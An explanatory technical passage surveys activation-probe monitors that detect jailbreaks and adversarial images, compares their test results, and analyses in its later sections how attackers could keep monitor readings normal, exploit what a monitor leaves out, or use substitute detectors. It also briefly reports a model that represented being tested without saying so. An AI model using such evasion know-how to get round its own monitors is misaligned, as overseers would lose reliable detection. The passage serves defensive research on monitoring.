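Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*, introduced one of the simplest monitors, NEARSIDE. They ran a model on pairs of inputs, one with an ordinary photograph and one with an adversarial image, and recorded the activation vector E at the last position of the last layer. They then averaged the differences over all n pairs:

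D = (1/n) Σ (E_adv − E_benign)

D points from the average of the ordinary inputs to the average of the adversarial ones. Wei and colleagues built their direction in the same way, but from refused and answered requests. NEARSIDE flags a new input if its projection onto this direction exceeds a threshold t:

E · D / ‖D‖ > t

The threshold is halfway between the average projections of the two training groups.

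Suppose activations had only two entries, with averages of (1, 2) for ordinary inputs and (4, 6) for adversarial ones. Then D is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length of 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The two averages project to 2.2 and 7.2, so t is 4.7. An input at (3, 5) projects to 5.8, and the monitor flags it. An input at (7, 0) projects to 4.2 and passes, even though it is further from the ordinary average than the adversarial average is.

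Huang and colleagues tested NEARSIDE on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, another early vision-language model. They made the adversarial images by repeatedly adjusting the pixels of photographs to make a harmful reply more likely. They kept an adversarial image and its original only if two automatic judges agreed that the adversarial image had produced a harmful reply and the original a harmless one. Average accuracy was 83.1% on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4. Since half the test inputs were adversarial, these figures correspond to average error rates of 0.169 and 0.065. These errors were measured at a threshold fixed in advance, whereas P_E is the error at the best threshold.

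The test used new photographs and new harmful texts, but its adversarial images were made the same way as those in the training data, so it doesn't show how well NEARSIDE would detect an unfamiliar kind of attack.

Even with a familiar attack, the threshold did not always work on new data. On one of the three LLaVA test sets, NEARSIDE caught only 43% of the adversarial images. Adversarial and benign images still had different projections, but the threshold set on the training data did not separate them well. Huang and colleagues report that a threshold of −13 would have caught 87.6%. They found that value by looking at the test results, so 87.6% isn't a fair measure of performance, but it suggests the direction was still useful.

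### Trained probes

A linear probe also multiplies the activations by a vector, but it learns the vector from labelled examples:

p = σ(w · e + b)

Here e is the activation vector, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b to reduce classification errors. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability that the input is harmful.

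The direction between two averages does not reflect how activations vary within each group. A trained probe can account for this variation, as the Fisher discriminant does. In the earlier example of two correlated features, accounting for it lowered P_E from 0.31 to 0.13.

A probe needs enough data, because it has one weight for every entry in the activation vector. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe at each layer of three models, using only 100 harmless and 100 harmful inputs. With 4,096 activations per layer, a linear probe can separate almost any 200 inputs perfectly, even with random labels, so it has to be tested on inputs it wasn't trained on. On a further 100 pairs, accuracy exceeded 90% from about the fourth layer onwards.

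The harmful training inputs were openly harmful requests with matching pictures, and none used a jailbreak. The harmless ones were questions about images from a visual reasoning dataset. The probes may therefore have learned partly to distinguish instructions from questions.

### Combining the layers

Liang and colleagues' detector, Learning to Detect, turns each input into a list of probe scores, one per layer:

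S = [p₁, p₂, …, p_L]

The monitor keeps only layers where the probe was at least 90% accurate on the validation pairs. On average, jailbreak inputs scored lower than openly harmful requests but higher than harmless inputs. The researchers suggest that attacks designed to change the model's output still leave traces in earlier layers. At individual layers, though, the scores of jailbreaks and harmless inputs overlapped considerably.

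The detector therefore examines the whole list with an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Liang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 320 harmless inputs, so it learned to reconstruct the patterns of scores that are common among them. Its score for a new input is the squared reconstruction error:

δ = ‖Ŝ − S‖²

where Ŝ is the reconstructed list. Suppose three layers give scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, and the autoencoder returns 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Then δ is 0 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. The detector flags the input if δ is above a threshold, which was about 0.25 for LLaVA-1.6.

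The detector was tested on six jailbreak methods that were not in its training data. Four manipulate the prompt, and two compute changes to the image. The average AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was 0.982 on LLaVA-1.6, 0.984 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.971 on CogVLM. The worst result was 0.880. Replacing the autoencoder with a rule that flags an input if any layer's score is unusually high lowered the average AUC to between 0.86 and 0.88.

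An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, reported an average AUC of 0.9999 on five of these attacks. Some competing detectors' scores rose between versions and others fell, so the test data probably changed. The near-perfect result evidently depended on details of the original test.

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, also combine scores from several layers, but they choose their directions without training a probe. A language model multiplies its final activation vector by a matrix U to give every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. HiddenDetect applies U to the activations at earlier layers as well. It compares the resulting scores with a refusal vector r, which has a 1 for each of 20 tokens, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful", and a 0 for all others:

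F_l = cos(U e_l, r)

To calculate this cosine, the detector adds the scores of the 20 tokens and divides the sum by a number that depends on the size of all the scores. The sum is proportional to a projection of the activations onto a fixed direction, so HiddenDetect also measures one direction per layer. It derives that direction from a list of words instead of labelled inputs.

Jiang and colleagues used six harmless and six harmful prompts to find the layers where this refusal signal was most informative. In LLaVA-1.6, these were layers 16 to 29. HiddenDetect adds up the values of F_l over that range, with half weight on the first and last layers, and compares the total with a threshold. On one set of images containing written requests, using only the chosen layers instead of all of them raised the AUC from 0.640 to 0.830.

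In Jiang and colleagues' own tests, the detector's average AUC was 0.922 on LLaVA-1.6, 0.903 on CogVLM and 0.826 on Qwen-VL. But the test attacks were not entirely new to the detector, because some of the six harmful prompts had the same format as some of them, such as a picture of an empty numbered list that the model has to fill in.

HiddenDetect did less well in Liang and colleagues' tests, with an average AUC of 0.823 on LLaVA-1.6. Its AUC was only 0.327 on an attack called MML, which disguises the request in the image and has the model decode it. A value below 0.5 means that the detector usually rated the attacks as less suspicious than the harmless inputs. The model may not have decoded the request by the end of the input, in which case refusal words would not yet score highly. Learning to Detect reached 0.965 on the same attack, perhaps because its autoencoder responds to any unusual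 pattern of scores.

### Comparing an input with stored examples

A detector can also keep the activations of its training inputs and look up the ones most similar to a new input. SALLIE, which Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, developed at the software company Intuit, stores about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples. At each layer it finds the k stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the new one. The layer's score is the fraction of these neighbours that are malicious, and SALLIE averages the scores over a range of layers:

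p̄ = average over layers of (malicious neighbours / k)

If k is 5 and three layers have 4, 5 and 3 malicious neighbours, their scores are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6. The average is 0.8, which is above the 0.65 threshold that Azov and colleagues selected for text inputs to the open model Phi-3.5-vision, so SALLIE would flag the input at that threshold.

A linear probe separates harmful from harmless inputs with a flat boundary. SALLIE's stored examples allow a boundary of almost any shape, but they require far more memory and computation. For images on Phi-3.5, SALLIE compares vectors of 3,072 numbers at eight layers, so 65,000 stored examples contain about 1.6 billion numbers. On Gemma 3 4B, searching the full vectors took about a second per image, and compressing each one to 64 numbers would cut this to less than 0.05 seconds.

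The test set contained about 1,000 harmless and 1,550 malicious inputs. The malicious ones included jailbreaks and prompt injections. Prompt injections are instructions, for instance inside a web page, that try to override those from a system's developer or user. The image injections came from two benchmarks that Azov and colleagues had kept out of the training data. The text injections came from a source that also supplied training examples, although the prompts were different.

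On Phi-3.5, SALLIE's false-alarm and miss rates averaged 0.125. On the same test set, the average was 0.35 for HiddenDetect and 0.06 for GPT-4.1-Mini, a commercial language model that classified the inputs directly. SALLIE caught all 646 image attacks but flagged 11% of the harmless images, although Azov and colleagues had chosen a threshold that flagged no more than 0.1% of harmless inputs in their validation data.

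SALLIE's image thresholds also differed greatly between models. On Phi-3.5, SALLIE checked 88 neighbours, 11 in each of eight layers, and flagged an image if about six were malicious. On Gemma 3, it checked 187 neighbours and flagged an image only if about 178 were malicious. The Gemma 3 version raised no false alarms on images, but it missed 29% of the image attacks, including all 140 from one of the new benchmarks.

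All four detectors use activations from the last position of the input, and these may not reflect everything that came before. When Azov and colleagues averaged Gemma 3's activations over all positions instead, SALLIE caught 76% of the 140 attacks it had missed. But averaging also made it flag more than 80% of harmless text inputs.

| Detector | Layers used | Data used to build it | Attacks in the test |
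|---|---|---|---|
| NEARSIDE | Last layer | Ordinary and adversarial images | Same method, with new images and texts |
| HiddenDetect | A range chosen for each model, 16–29 in LLaVA-1.6 | 20 refusal tokens and 12 prompts | Some in the same format as the prompts |
| Learning to Detect | All layers with an accurate probe | Harmless and openly harmful requests | Six jailbreak methods, all new |
| SALLIE | A range chosen for each model | About 65,000 inputs, including attacks | Some from new sources, some from familiar ones |

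None of the four teams tested its detector against an attack designed to evade it. Liang and colleagues say their evaluation does not cover attacks that manipulate internal activations.

### Probes at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described probes for their commercial models. Their papers report tests on text rather than images, but show how probes perform on realistic traffic.

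Cunningham and colleagues built a system to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At each token, their linear probe combines the activations from all layers into one long vector and calculates a score. It scores the model's answer as well as the user's input, so the system can interrupt an answer partway through.

Training such a probe poses a problem, because a label applies to a whole conversation. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless request, but only one becomes harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues give position t a weight that grows with its score z_t:

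weight_t = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_s)

The sum runs over all positions s in the conversation. A position with a score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score, even if the conversation later becomes harmful. The score at each position is an average over 16 tokens, so one odd token can't trigger an alarm.

The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges that people had written to get around the company's safeguards. It did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one three times the size, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, and it did worse when it used fewer layers.

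Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone or averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers. All three were trained on the same kind of data, but the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. As with filters in a rich model, a second detector is most useful if it responds differently from the first.

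In the final system, the probe checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines both scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. It needed about one-eighth as much computation as an earlier system whose first stage was a small language model.

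People hired to break the system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, a method that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions, but no method that worked for all eight. Testers of the earlier system, which had no probe, found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 1.7, so finding only one is weak evidence that the probe made the system harder to break, though it more clearly lowered costs.

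These testers could change their approach when an attempt failed, which wasn't possible for the attacks in the four research tests. But they faced the probe and the classifier together, so the result can't show how hard it would be to evade the probe alone.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested the probe by itself. They trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest was a linear probe that averages its scores over all n tokens in the prompt:

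f = (1/n) Σ w · x_j

Here x_j is the activation vector at token j. The probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those hidden in very long ones. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 50 belong to a harmful request and score 4 each, while the rest score −1. The request barely changes the average, which is still almost exactly −1.

The probe could instead use the highest average over any short stretch of text, which would be 4 in this example. But a long prompt contains many stretches, and each could trigger a false alarm. If a harmless prompt contained 900,000 stretches, and each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, the monitor would flag about 59% of such prompts. A linear probe that used the highest running average missed 2% of the long attacks but flagged 14% of long harmless prompts.

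Kramár and colleagues selected a design that processes the activations with a small neural network, then takes the highest weighted average over any ten tokens. Although they trained it only on short prompts, it missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash itself was also tested as a separate classifier. It and the selected probe each missed about 9% of ordinary short attacks. On a set of known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2% and the classifier 9%. But when another model rewrote each attack as part of a story, the probe missed 42% and the classifier 21%. Nobody had optimised these stories against the probe, so even a general disguise raised its miss rate to more than four times that for ordinary short attacks.

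Kramár and colleagues report that combining a probe with a language model can produce slightly fewer errors than using either alone, although the uncertainty is large. The combined system consults the language model only when the probe's score is neither clearly high nor clearly low, which happens for about 8% of prompts. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

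Other monitors try to describe what activations mean instead of reducing them to a score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an activation vector into a written description and another to reconstruct the vector from that description. A more accurate reconstruction implies that the description contains more of the vector's information. Using this tool, they found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested but did not say so.

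Reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch unwanted behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies how models work internally, therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

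## Whether attackers on activation monitors are in the steganographer's position

HUGO's designers knew which 686 numbers the detector computed, kept them close to normal, and could still send their message. An attacker facing an activation monitor might hope to do the same with a jailbreak. The argument that the two contests will run alike has four premises:

1. The monitor bases its decision on an incomplete summary of the model's activations.
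2. The attacker can learn or estimate that summary.
3. The attacker can keep the summary looking like that of a harmless input.
4. The attack still works when the attacker does this.

All four held for steganographers in 2010. For activation monitors, it is easy to accept that the summary is incomplete, but much less clear that a jailbreak still works once the monitor's readings look harmless. The comparison with steganography largely depends on whether it does.

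### What a monitor leaves out

A short list of numbers can't form a complete feature space, so a monitor that reads only one projection of the activations has an incomplete one. In practice, this matters only if the rest of the activations would help distinguish attacks from harmless inputs.

Wei and colleagues measure the cosine between their jailbreak direction and the shift that an image causes in the activations. The cosine tends to be above 0.3 for jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs. At a cosine of 0.3, the direction accounts for only 9% (0.3²) of the shift's squared length. The other 91% includes ordinary picture content, but may also include traces of the attack.

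A model may not represent harm with a single direction either. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a study of an open language model, found that the directions for different kinds of harm are related but do not converge on a single direction. It also found that a direction can pick up superficial features of the wording, so a high score on familiar data can be misleading.

Experiments on text jailbreaks show that the choice of direction affects which attacks a monitor can catch. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured two directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. One separates harmful from harmless requests at the last token of the user's request. The other relates to refusal, and they measured it a few tokens later, just before the answer starts. In Llama, an attack that gives the model a persona lowered the refusal reading but left the harm reading high. An attack that rewords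 the request did the opposite. A monitor that reads only one direction would therefore miss an attack that the other might catch, much as changing the crop exposed messages that the original JPEG features had missed. A third attack, CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, lowered both readings.

### Kerckhoffs' principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. Today cryptographers usually take this to mean that only the key should need to be secret.

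Steganographers can't adopt Kerckhoffs's principle unchanged, as Beneš and Böhme's *Kerckhoffs in Prison* explains. If everything except the key were public, Wendy would have the cover and could compare it with what Alice sends. When Alice overwrites last bits, Wendy would then fail only if every message bit happened to match the bit already there. For a 10-bit message, the chance of that is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. The paper therefore states a version for the prisoners' problem, in which the key and the particular cover stay secret but Wendy knows the embedding program and the source of the covers. It also describes weaker wardens, who may lack the program, the source or both.

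The principle applies to whichever system someone claims is secure. In steganography that system is Alice's embedding program, so researchers assume that Wendy knows it. In jailbreak detection it is the defender's monitor, so a cautious designer should assume that the attacker knows the model, the direction and the threshold.

An ordinary monitor has nothing that works like a key. *Adversarial Multimedia Forensics* (Barni, Stamm and Tondi) describes one possibility from the detection of manipulated images, using a secret key to select the detector's features at random. Researchers found this effective for detectors that use support vector machines, even against attacks designed with full knowledge of the detector.

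Assuming a fully informed attacker gives a safety margin, but real attackers often know less. Barni and colleagues distinguish perfect knowledge of a detector from limited knowledge, and attackers of activation monitors can have either.

| Situation | What the attacker can calculate | Knowledge of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Open model, published monitor | Activations and the monitor's exact score | Perfect |
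| Open model, hidden monitor | Activations and an estimate of the score | Limited |
| Private model, hidden monitor | Neither, but can see the system's replies | Very limited |

Keeping the direction secret offers little protection for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Wei and colleagues estimated their direction ten times, each time from a random 50 jailbreaks and 50 refused requests, and the results closely matched the direction from the full dataset. They also calculated directions from nine combinations of dataset and image type. At layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, every pair of these directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. An outsider with different data could therefore get a similar direction.

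An attacker's estimate of the defender's direction may not be close enough, though, even if the two are similar. If a shift points exactly along the defender's direction and the attacker removes the part along an estimate that has a cosine of 0.7 with it, 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of the monitor's reading remains.

An attacker needs to evade a monitor only when someone else runs the model, such as a company that offers an open model as an online service. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the monitor out.

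Anthropic and Google keep their models' parameters private but have published the general designs of their probes. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes these designs as "strikingly similar", so an outsider could guess roughly how another company's probe works. But the outsider can't calculate that probe's readings without the model.

An attacker in this position could build a substitute detector and hope that whatever fools it also fools the real one. According to Barni and colleagues, this approach is unreliable against standard classifiers trained on different data, but works in many situations against deep networks. A probe on a private language model resembles both, since it is a simple classifier that depends on a deep network.

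Attackers who can only send queries learn the least from each attempt. They see an answer or a refusal, and may not know whether a refusal came from the model, the probe or a second classifier. The premise that attackers can learn the summary therefore holds for open models with published monitors, but is much less certain for private ones.

### Keeping the readings normal

Anyone can get a normal reading by sending a holiday photo with a harmless question, but it is harder to get one with an input that also gets a harmful answer.

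A monitor that compares one projection with a threshold imposes only one condition on each input, but an attacker can vary 338,688 colour values in a 336 by 336 pixel image, the input size for LLaVA-1.5. The condition is also loose, because the monitor has to let through the whole range of harmless inputs. For example, the defence that Wei and colleagues built on their direction does nothing to inputs with a cosine of 0.2 or less.

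Monitors that use more of the activations, such as the probe that Cunningham and colleagues built, are harder to evade, because an attacker would have to keep the monitor's scores low throughout an answer that they influence only indirectly.

Some attacks may evade simpler monitors without being designed to. CodeAttack was not designed to evade a monitor that used Chua and colleagues' two directions, but its readings on both were close to those of harmless prompts. The attack succeeded in 35% of attempts on Llama and 42% on Qwen.

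Findings on attackers who adapt to activation-based defences are mixed. Wei and colleagues report that such attackers had low success against their own defence, but the techniques of Kramár and colleagues gave little protection.

### A jailbreak has to change the answer

A secret message doesn't change how the photograph carrying it opens or looks, and Bob extracts the message later, out of the warden's sight. The Feature Correction Method could therefore repair the features in one part of the image without disturbing the message in another.

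A jailbreak has to act on the model while the monitor is measuring it, and its effect must pass through the layers that the monitor reads. If the effect must also pass through the monitored direction, the attacker cannot keep the reading normal without making the attack fail.

A linear example makes this more exact. Suppose that moving the activations one unit along a direction *u* makes the model answer a harmful request, while the monitor reads a direction *m*. Let ρ be the cosine between them. To keep the monitor's reading fixed, the attacker can use only the part of *u* that is perpendicular to *m*. The shortest shift that still makes the model answer then has length

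L = 1 / √(1 − ρ²)

| Cosine between *u* and *m* | Shift needed with the reading held fixed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 |
| 1 | Impossible |

Even a cosine of 0.9 makes the attacker's task only a little more than twice as hard by this measure. Evasion is impossible only if the directions coincide. In a real model, the attacker also has other routes, because the answer depends on many directions and on tokens that the monitor may not read. However, a large shift may damage the answer.

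The example leaves out the difference between refusal and harm. A model answers harmless requests as well as successful jailbreaks, so a weak refusal signal is normal for both. If a monitor looks for signs of refusal, an attack that suppresses refusal makes the model more likely to answer and also makes the input look more harmless. The monitored activations help determine the model's behaviour, but here that helps the attacker.

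An attacker has to choose between evading a monitor and getting a harmful answer only if the monitor measures something that a harmful answer requires and a harmless one does not. One candidate is the model's internal representation of the request as harmful.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this representation in text models. They found that harmful requests had similar activations at the last token of the user's request, whether or not the model refused them. At the last token of the full prompt, the activations instead grouped by whether the model would refuse, so harmful requests it would answer resembled harmless ones.

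They then asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm and shifted the activations along each direction. Shifting them along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though doing so could make the models refuse harmless requests.

Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal without reversing the harm signal. Training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the harm signal. A detector that used the harm signal correctly classified 75% of persuasive jailbreaks of Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

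Wei and colleagues report something similar for vision-language models. Successful jailbreaks formed a group separate from both refused requests and harmless inputs. The activation pattern that varied most across inputs separated harmful inputs from harmless ones, and the pattern that varied second most separated refused requests from answered ones. Many of the harmful answers contained safety warnings. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model detects the harm but fails to refuse.

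Other researchers have proposed that adding an image makes it harder for the model to recognise harm at all. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) adopts this account, in which the image shifts the model's activations and makes safe and unsafe requests harder to tell apart. If so, the harm signal a monitor needs would weaken as the attack succeeds.

Wei and colleagues object that the evidence for this account comes mainly from requests whose harmful part appears only in the picture. The text might ask how to perform "this activity" while the image shows the activity. Such a request differs from the original in its wording as well as in having an image, and the model may not work out what the picture means. Wei and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping the text openly harmful. But an attacker can put the harmful part in the picture, so Wei and colleagues'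 account may be right about openly harmful text and still not cover every attack.

The harm signal may also return once the model starts answering. When Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer, the persona and rewording attacks looked much like ordinary harmful requests, even where the prompt activations had not. CodeAttack still gave weaker readings, but they were distinguishable from those of harmless answers. This is some reason to think that writing a harmful answer requires activations that a monitor can detect, although these attacks were not designed to suppress them.

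### When a direction is only correlated with harm

A direction in activation space can separate harmful from harmless inputs without helping to cause the model's answer. For example, if the harmful requests in a training set mention weapons more often than the harmless inputs do, a probe may partly learn to detect mentions of weapons. An attacker who avoids the usual wording about weapons could then lower the probe's score without weakening the attack.

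In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found that activations at many layers separated jailbreak prompts from harmless ones, but they did not conclude that those layers cause jailbreaks. Skipping the layers with the strongest jailbreak signals blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts. Because they counted incoherent output as a successful defence, this result shows that the layers matter for producing harmful answers, but not that the detected signal does.

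Even a direction that clearly affects a model's output may not control whether the model answers. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes an experiment on the open model Gemma-2-9B-IT, using a direction from normal to harmful requests. Adding this direction at layer 20 raised the rate of content-safety words in the model's refusals from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, but the model still refused. Random directions gave a rate of at most 2.16.

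A commenter on Zhao and colleagues' online post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* raised a related objection. When the model was asked whether a request could cause harm, the refusal direction mostly produced the answer "No". The commenter pointed out that this answers the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer it. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by making refusal-related words more likely, and that its name mainly describes this effect.

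*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests more directly what refusal depends on. It takes matched pairs of requests with opposite outcomes, copies part of one request's activations into the model's processing of the other, and measures how far the refusal signal moves.

In the open model OLMo-3, copying 16 directions related to moral content produced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgement, but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction produced 33% of the effect on refusal. The contrast between judgement and refusal is uncertain because it is based on only 42 pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, moral content produced 85% of the effect on refusal. A direction that matters in one model may therefore matter much less in another, which is also a problem for attackers who use an open model as a substitute for a private one.

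Reblitz-Richardson notes that a direction can vary a lot without being causally relevant. Copying the direction that varied most between the OLMo-3 pairs moved refusal by only 3% of the full effect and judgement by 5%.

Another of these experiments shows why controls are necessary. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B along the harm direction first appeared to reverse 23% of its judgements about whether requests were harmful. In a new test that used random directions of the same size as controls, pushing along the harm direction reversed none.

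### What would settle the question

An intervention can show that a direction is sufficient for a jailbreak, or that existing jailbreaks depend on it. Wei and colleagues found evidence of both. Adding their jailbreak direction to harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused turned 67.7% to 80.1% of them into jailbreaks. On openly harmful requests with pictures and printed keywords, removing the image's shift along that direction lowered the jailbreak success rate from 84.9% to 12.4%. Harmless inputs have little of this shift, which makes it a suitable signal for a monitor.

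But the 12.4% that still succeeded did so without much of the monitored signal. Some may be requests the model would have answered even without an image. When the harmful part appeared only in the picture, removing the shift lowered the success rate from 67.0% to 35.3%, so many of those requests could evidently succeed without it.

A model can answer without its refusal direction. When Reblitz-Richardson removed that direction from OLMo-3, the refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while the model's moral judgement was almost as accurate as before. The designers of a monitor that relies only on the refusal direction are therefore in much the same position as SPAM's designers, because an attack can succeed without it.

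The decisive test of whether jailbreaks need a harm signal would start with many successful jailbreaks of different kinds. A researcher would hold the monitored signal at a value typical of harmless inputs, both in the prompt and while the model writes, and leave the other activations alone. If the model still gave accurate harmful answers, the attacks don't need the signal. If the harmful answers failed while answers to harmless questions stayed good, the attacks probably do need it. Holding random directions fixed in the same way would show whether the damage was specific to the harm signal.

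Even then, a new attack might use a different route through the model. As with completeness, experiments could therefore refute the claim that every attack needs the signal, but could not prove it. The existing evidence supports the comparison with steganography for monitors that read only refusal. For monitors that read harm, especially while the model is answering, it is still unknown whether evading the monitor makes an attack less likely to succeed.

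### The defender can retrain the model and read its answers

A steganalyst can't change the photographs she examines, so if natural noise hides the traces of a message, she can only look for better features. A company that runs a language model can retrain it so that harmful inputs stand out more.

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned their models to produce strong harm and refusal signals together on harmful inputs and neither on harmless ones. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43% to 9% on Llama and from 63% to 13% on Qwen. The share of harmless prompts that Llama refused on one test also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5%. After training, the persona and rewording attacks produced activations close to those of openly harmful prompts, which should make these attacks easier for a monitor to detect as well as for the model to refuse.

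Fine-tuning can also separate the activations of harmful and harmless inputs in vision-language models. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) places activations for requests to locate things in images on a scale where 0 is typical of harmless text prompts and 1 of harmful ones. In VisionReasoner-7B, safety training raised the value for harmful requests from 0.08 to 0.49, but for harmless ones only from 0.04 to 0.11.

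This advantage has limits. Chua and colleagues' training strengthened signals that were already present, and CodeAttack produced little signal to strengthen. Its success rate on Llama fell only from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the new training. Retraining against a fixed set of attacks could also repeat MOD's mistake on the defender's side, by making those attacks easy to detect while leaving others unchanged.

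The defender can also read the model's answer and stop it before the attacker sees it. A harmful answer usually has to be intelligible to the attacker, whereas Wendy can't read Alice's message without the key.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) warns that even a probe that reads answers may react to particular words in an attack instead of its meaning. It recommends testing for this by putting the attack's opening text before harmless questions. If the probe stops those answers too, it may be catching the attack by recognising the opening.

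### The attacker can choose the image and try again

Alice has to hide an exact message in an image that looks as if it came from an ordinary source. A jailbreaker needs no particular cover and can use a photograph, a drawing or a blank square. Many different images might work, because the image only has to help get a useful answer.

An attacker can also adjust an image more finely than text. Changing a word replaces whole tokens, but a colour value usually has 256 levels, and a small change to it tends to move the activations only slightly. This finer control helps most when the attacker can calculate how each change will move the activations.

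The choice of image still matters to an attacker. Wei and colleagues added different amounts of noise to harmful pictures and found that the clearer the picture, the more often the model answered and the further the activations moved along the jailbreak direction. In those tests, the images that helped the attacker most were also the easiest to detect. An attacker may be able to find exceptions to this pattern.

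Repeated attempts help a jailbreaker more than they help Alice. If one attempt in 1,000 gets past the defences and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is 63%. Alice risks discovery with every image she sends. Beneš and Böhme describe how a warden can combine weak evidence from a batch of images into one decision. The company behind a private model can combine evidence from one account's requests in the same way, unless the attacker spreads them over many accounts or can practise on a copy of the model.

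## Steganalysis detectors tested on adversarial images

An attacker who computes small changes to a photograph leaves them in its pixels, whatever happens to the model's activations, so a steganalyst might find them without looking at the model. Most early tests of this idea used image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories. For a classifier, an adversarial image is one with small changes that make the classifier mislabel it.

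In 2018, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues argued in *Detecting Adversarial Examples* that detecting adversarial images is a steganalysis problem. Steganographers and attackers both start from an ordinary image, alter individual pixels and try to limit the distortion. But a steganographer wants the altered image to look statistically like an ordinary one, while an attacker wants to push it across the classifier's decision boundary. Larger changes push it further across but should also leave clearer traces. Schöttle and colleagues therefore expected steganalysis to work best on the images that classifiers are most likely to mislabel.

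### A linear filter on handwritten digits

Their detector predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours, using an old steganalysis filter:

x̂ = ½ (sum of the 4 side neighbours) − ¼ (sum of the 4 corner neighbours)

If all eight neighbours are 100, the prediction is 200 − 100 = 100. The detector subtracts each prediction from the pixel's actual value and averages the results over the image, giving less weight to pixels whose neighbours vary widely. It flags the image if this average exceeds the highest average among 50,000 unaltered training images. This threshold caused no false alarms in the tests.

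Schöttle and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the classifier's error but never changes a pixel by more than a limit ε. They attacked an ordinary network and one that its developers had retrained to label adversarial images correctly.

| Limit ε, in grey levels out of 255 | Detected, ordinary network | Detected, retrained network |
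|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0% | 0% |
| 26 | 53% | 0% |
| 38 | 98% | 0.1% |
| 77 | 100% | 5% |
| 102 | 100% | 85% |

Attacks on the retrained network were harder to detect because they changed pixels more uniformly, so each pixel's neighbours still predicted it well. But the retrained network correctly labelled most images with smaller changes. When Schöttle and colleagues combined the network with the filter, accuracy was at least 96% at every ε.

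They present this as a proof of concept, and the test was easy. Steganographers usually change pixels by one grey level, but the filter caught nothing when the change was 13 levels. Most of an MNIST image is plain background, which is far easier to predict than a photograph. The attack also wasn't designed to avoid the filter.

### Rich features on photographs

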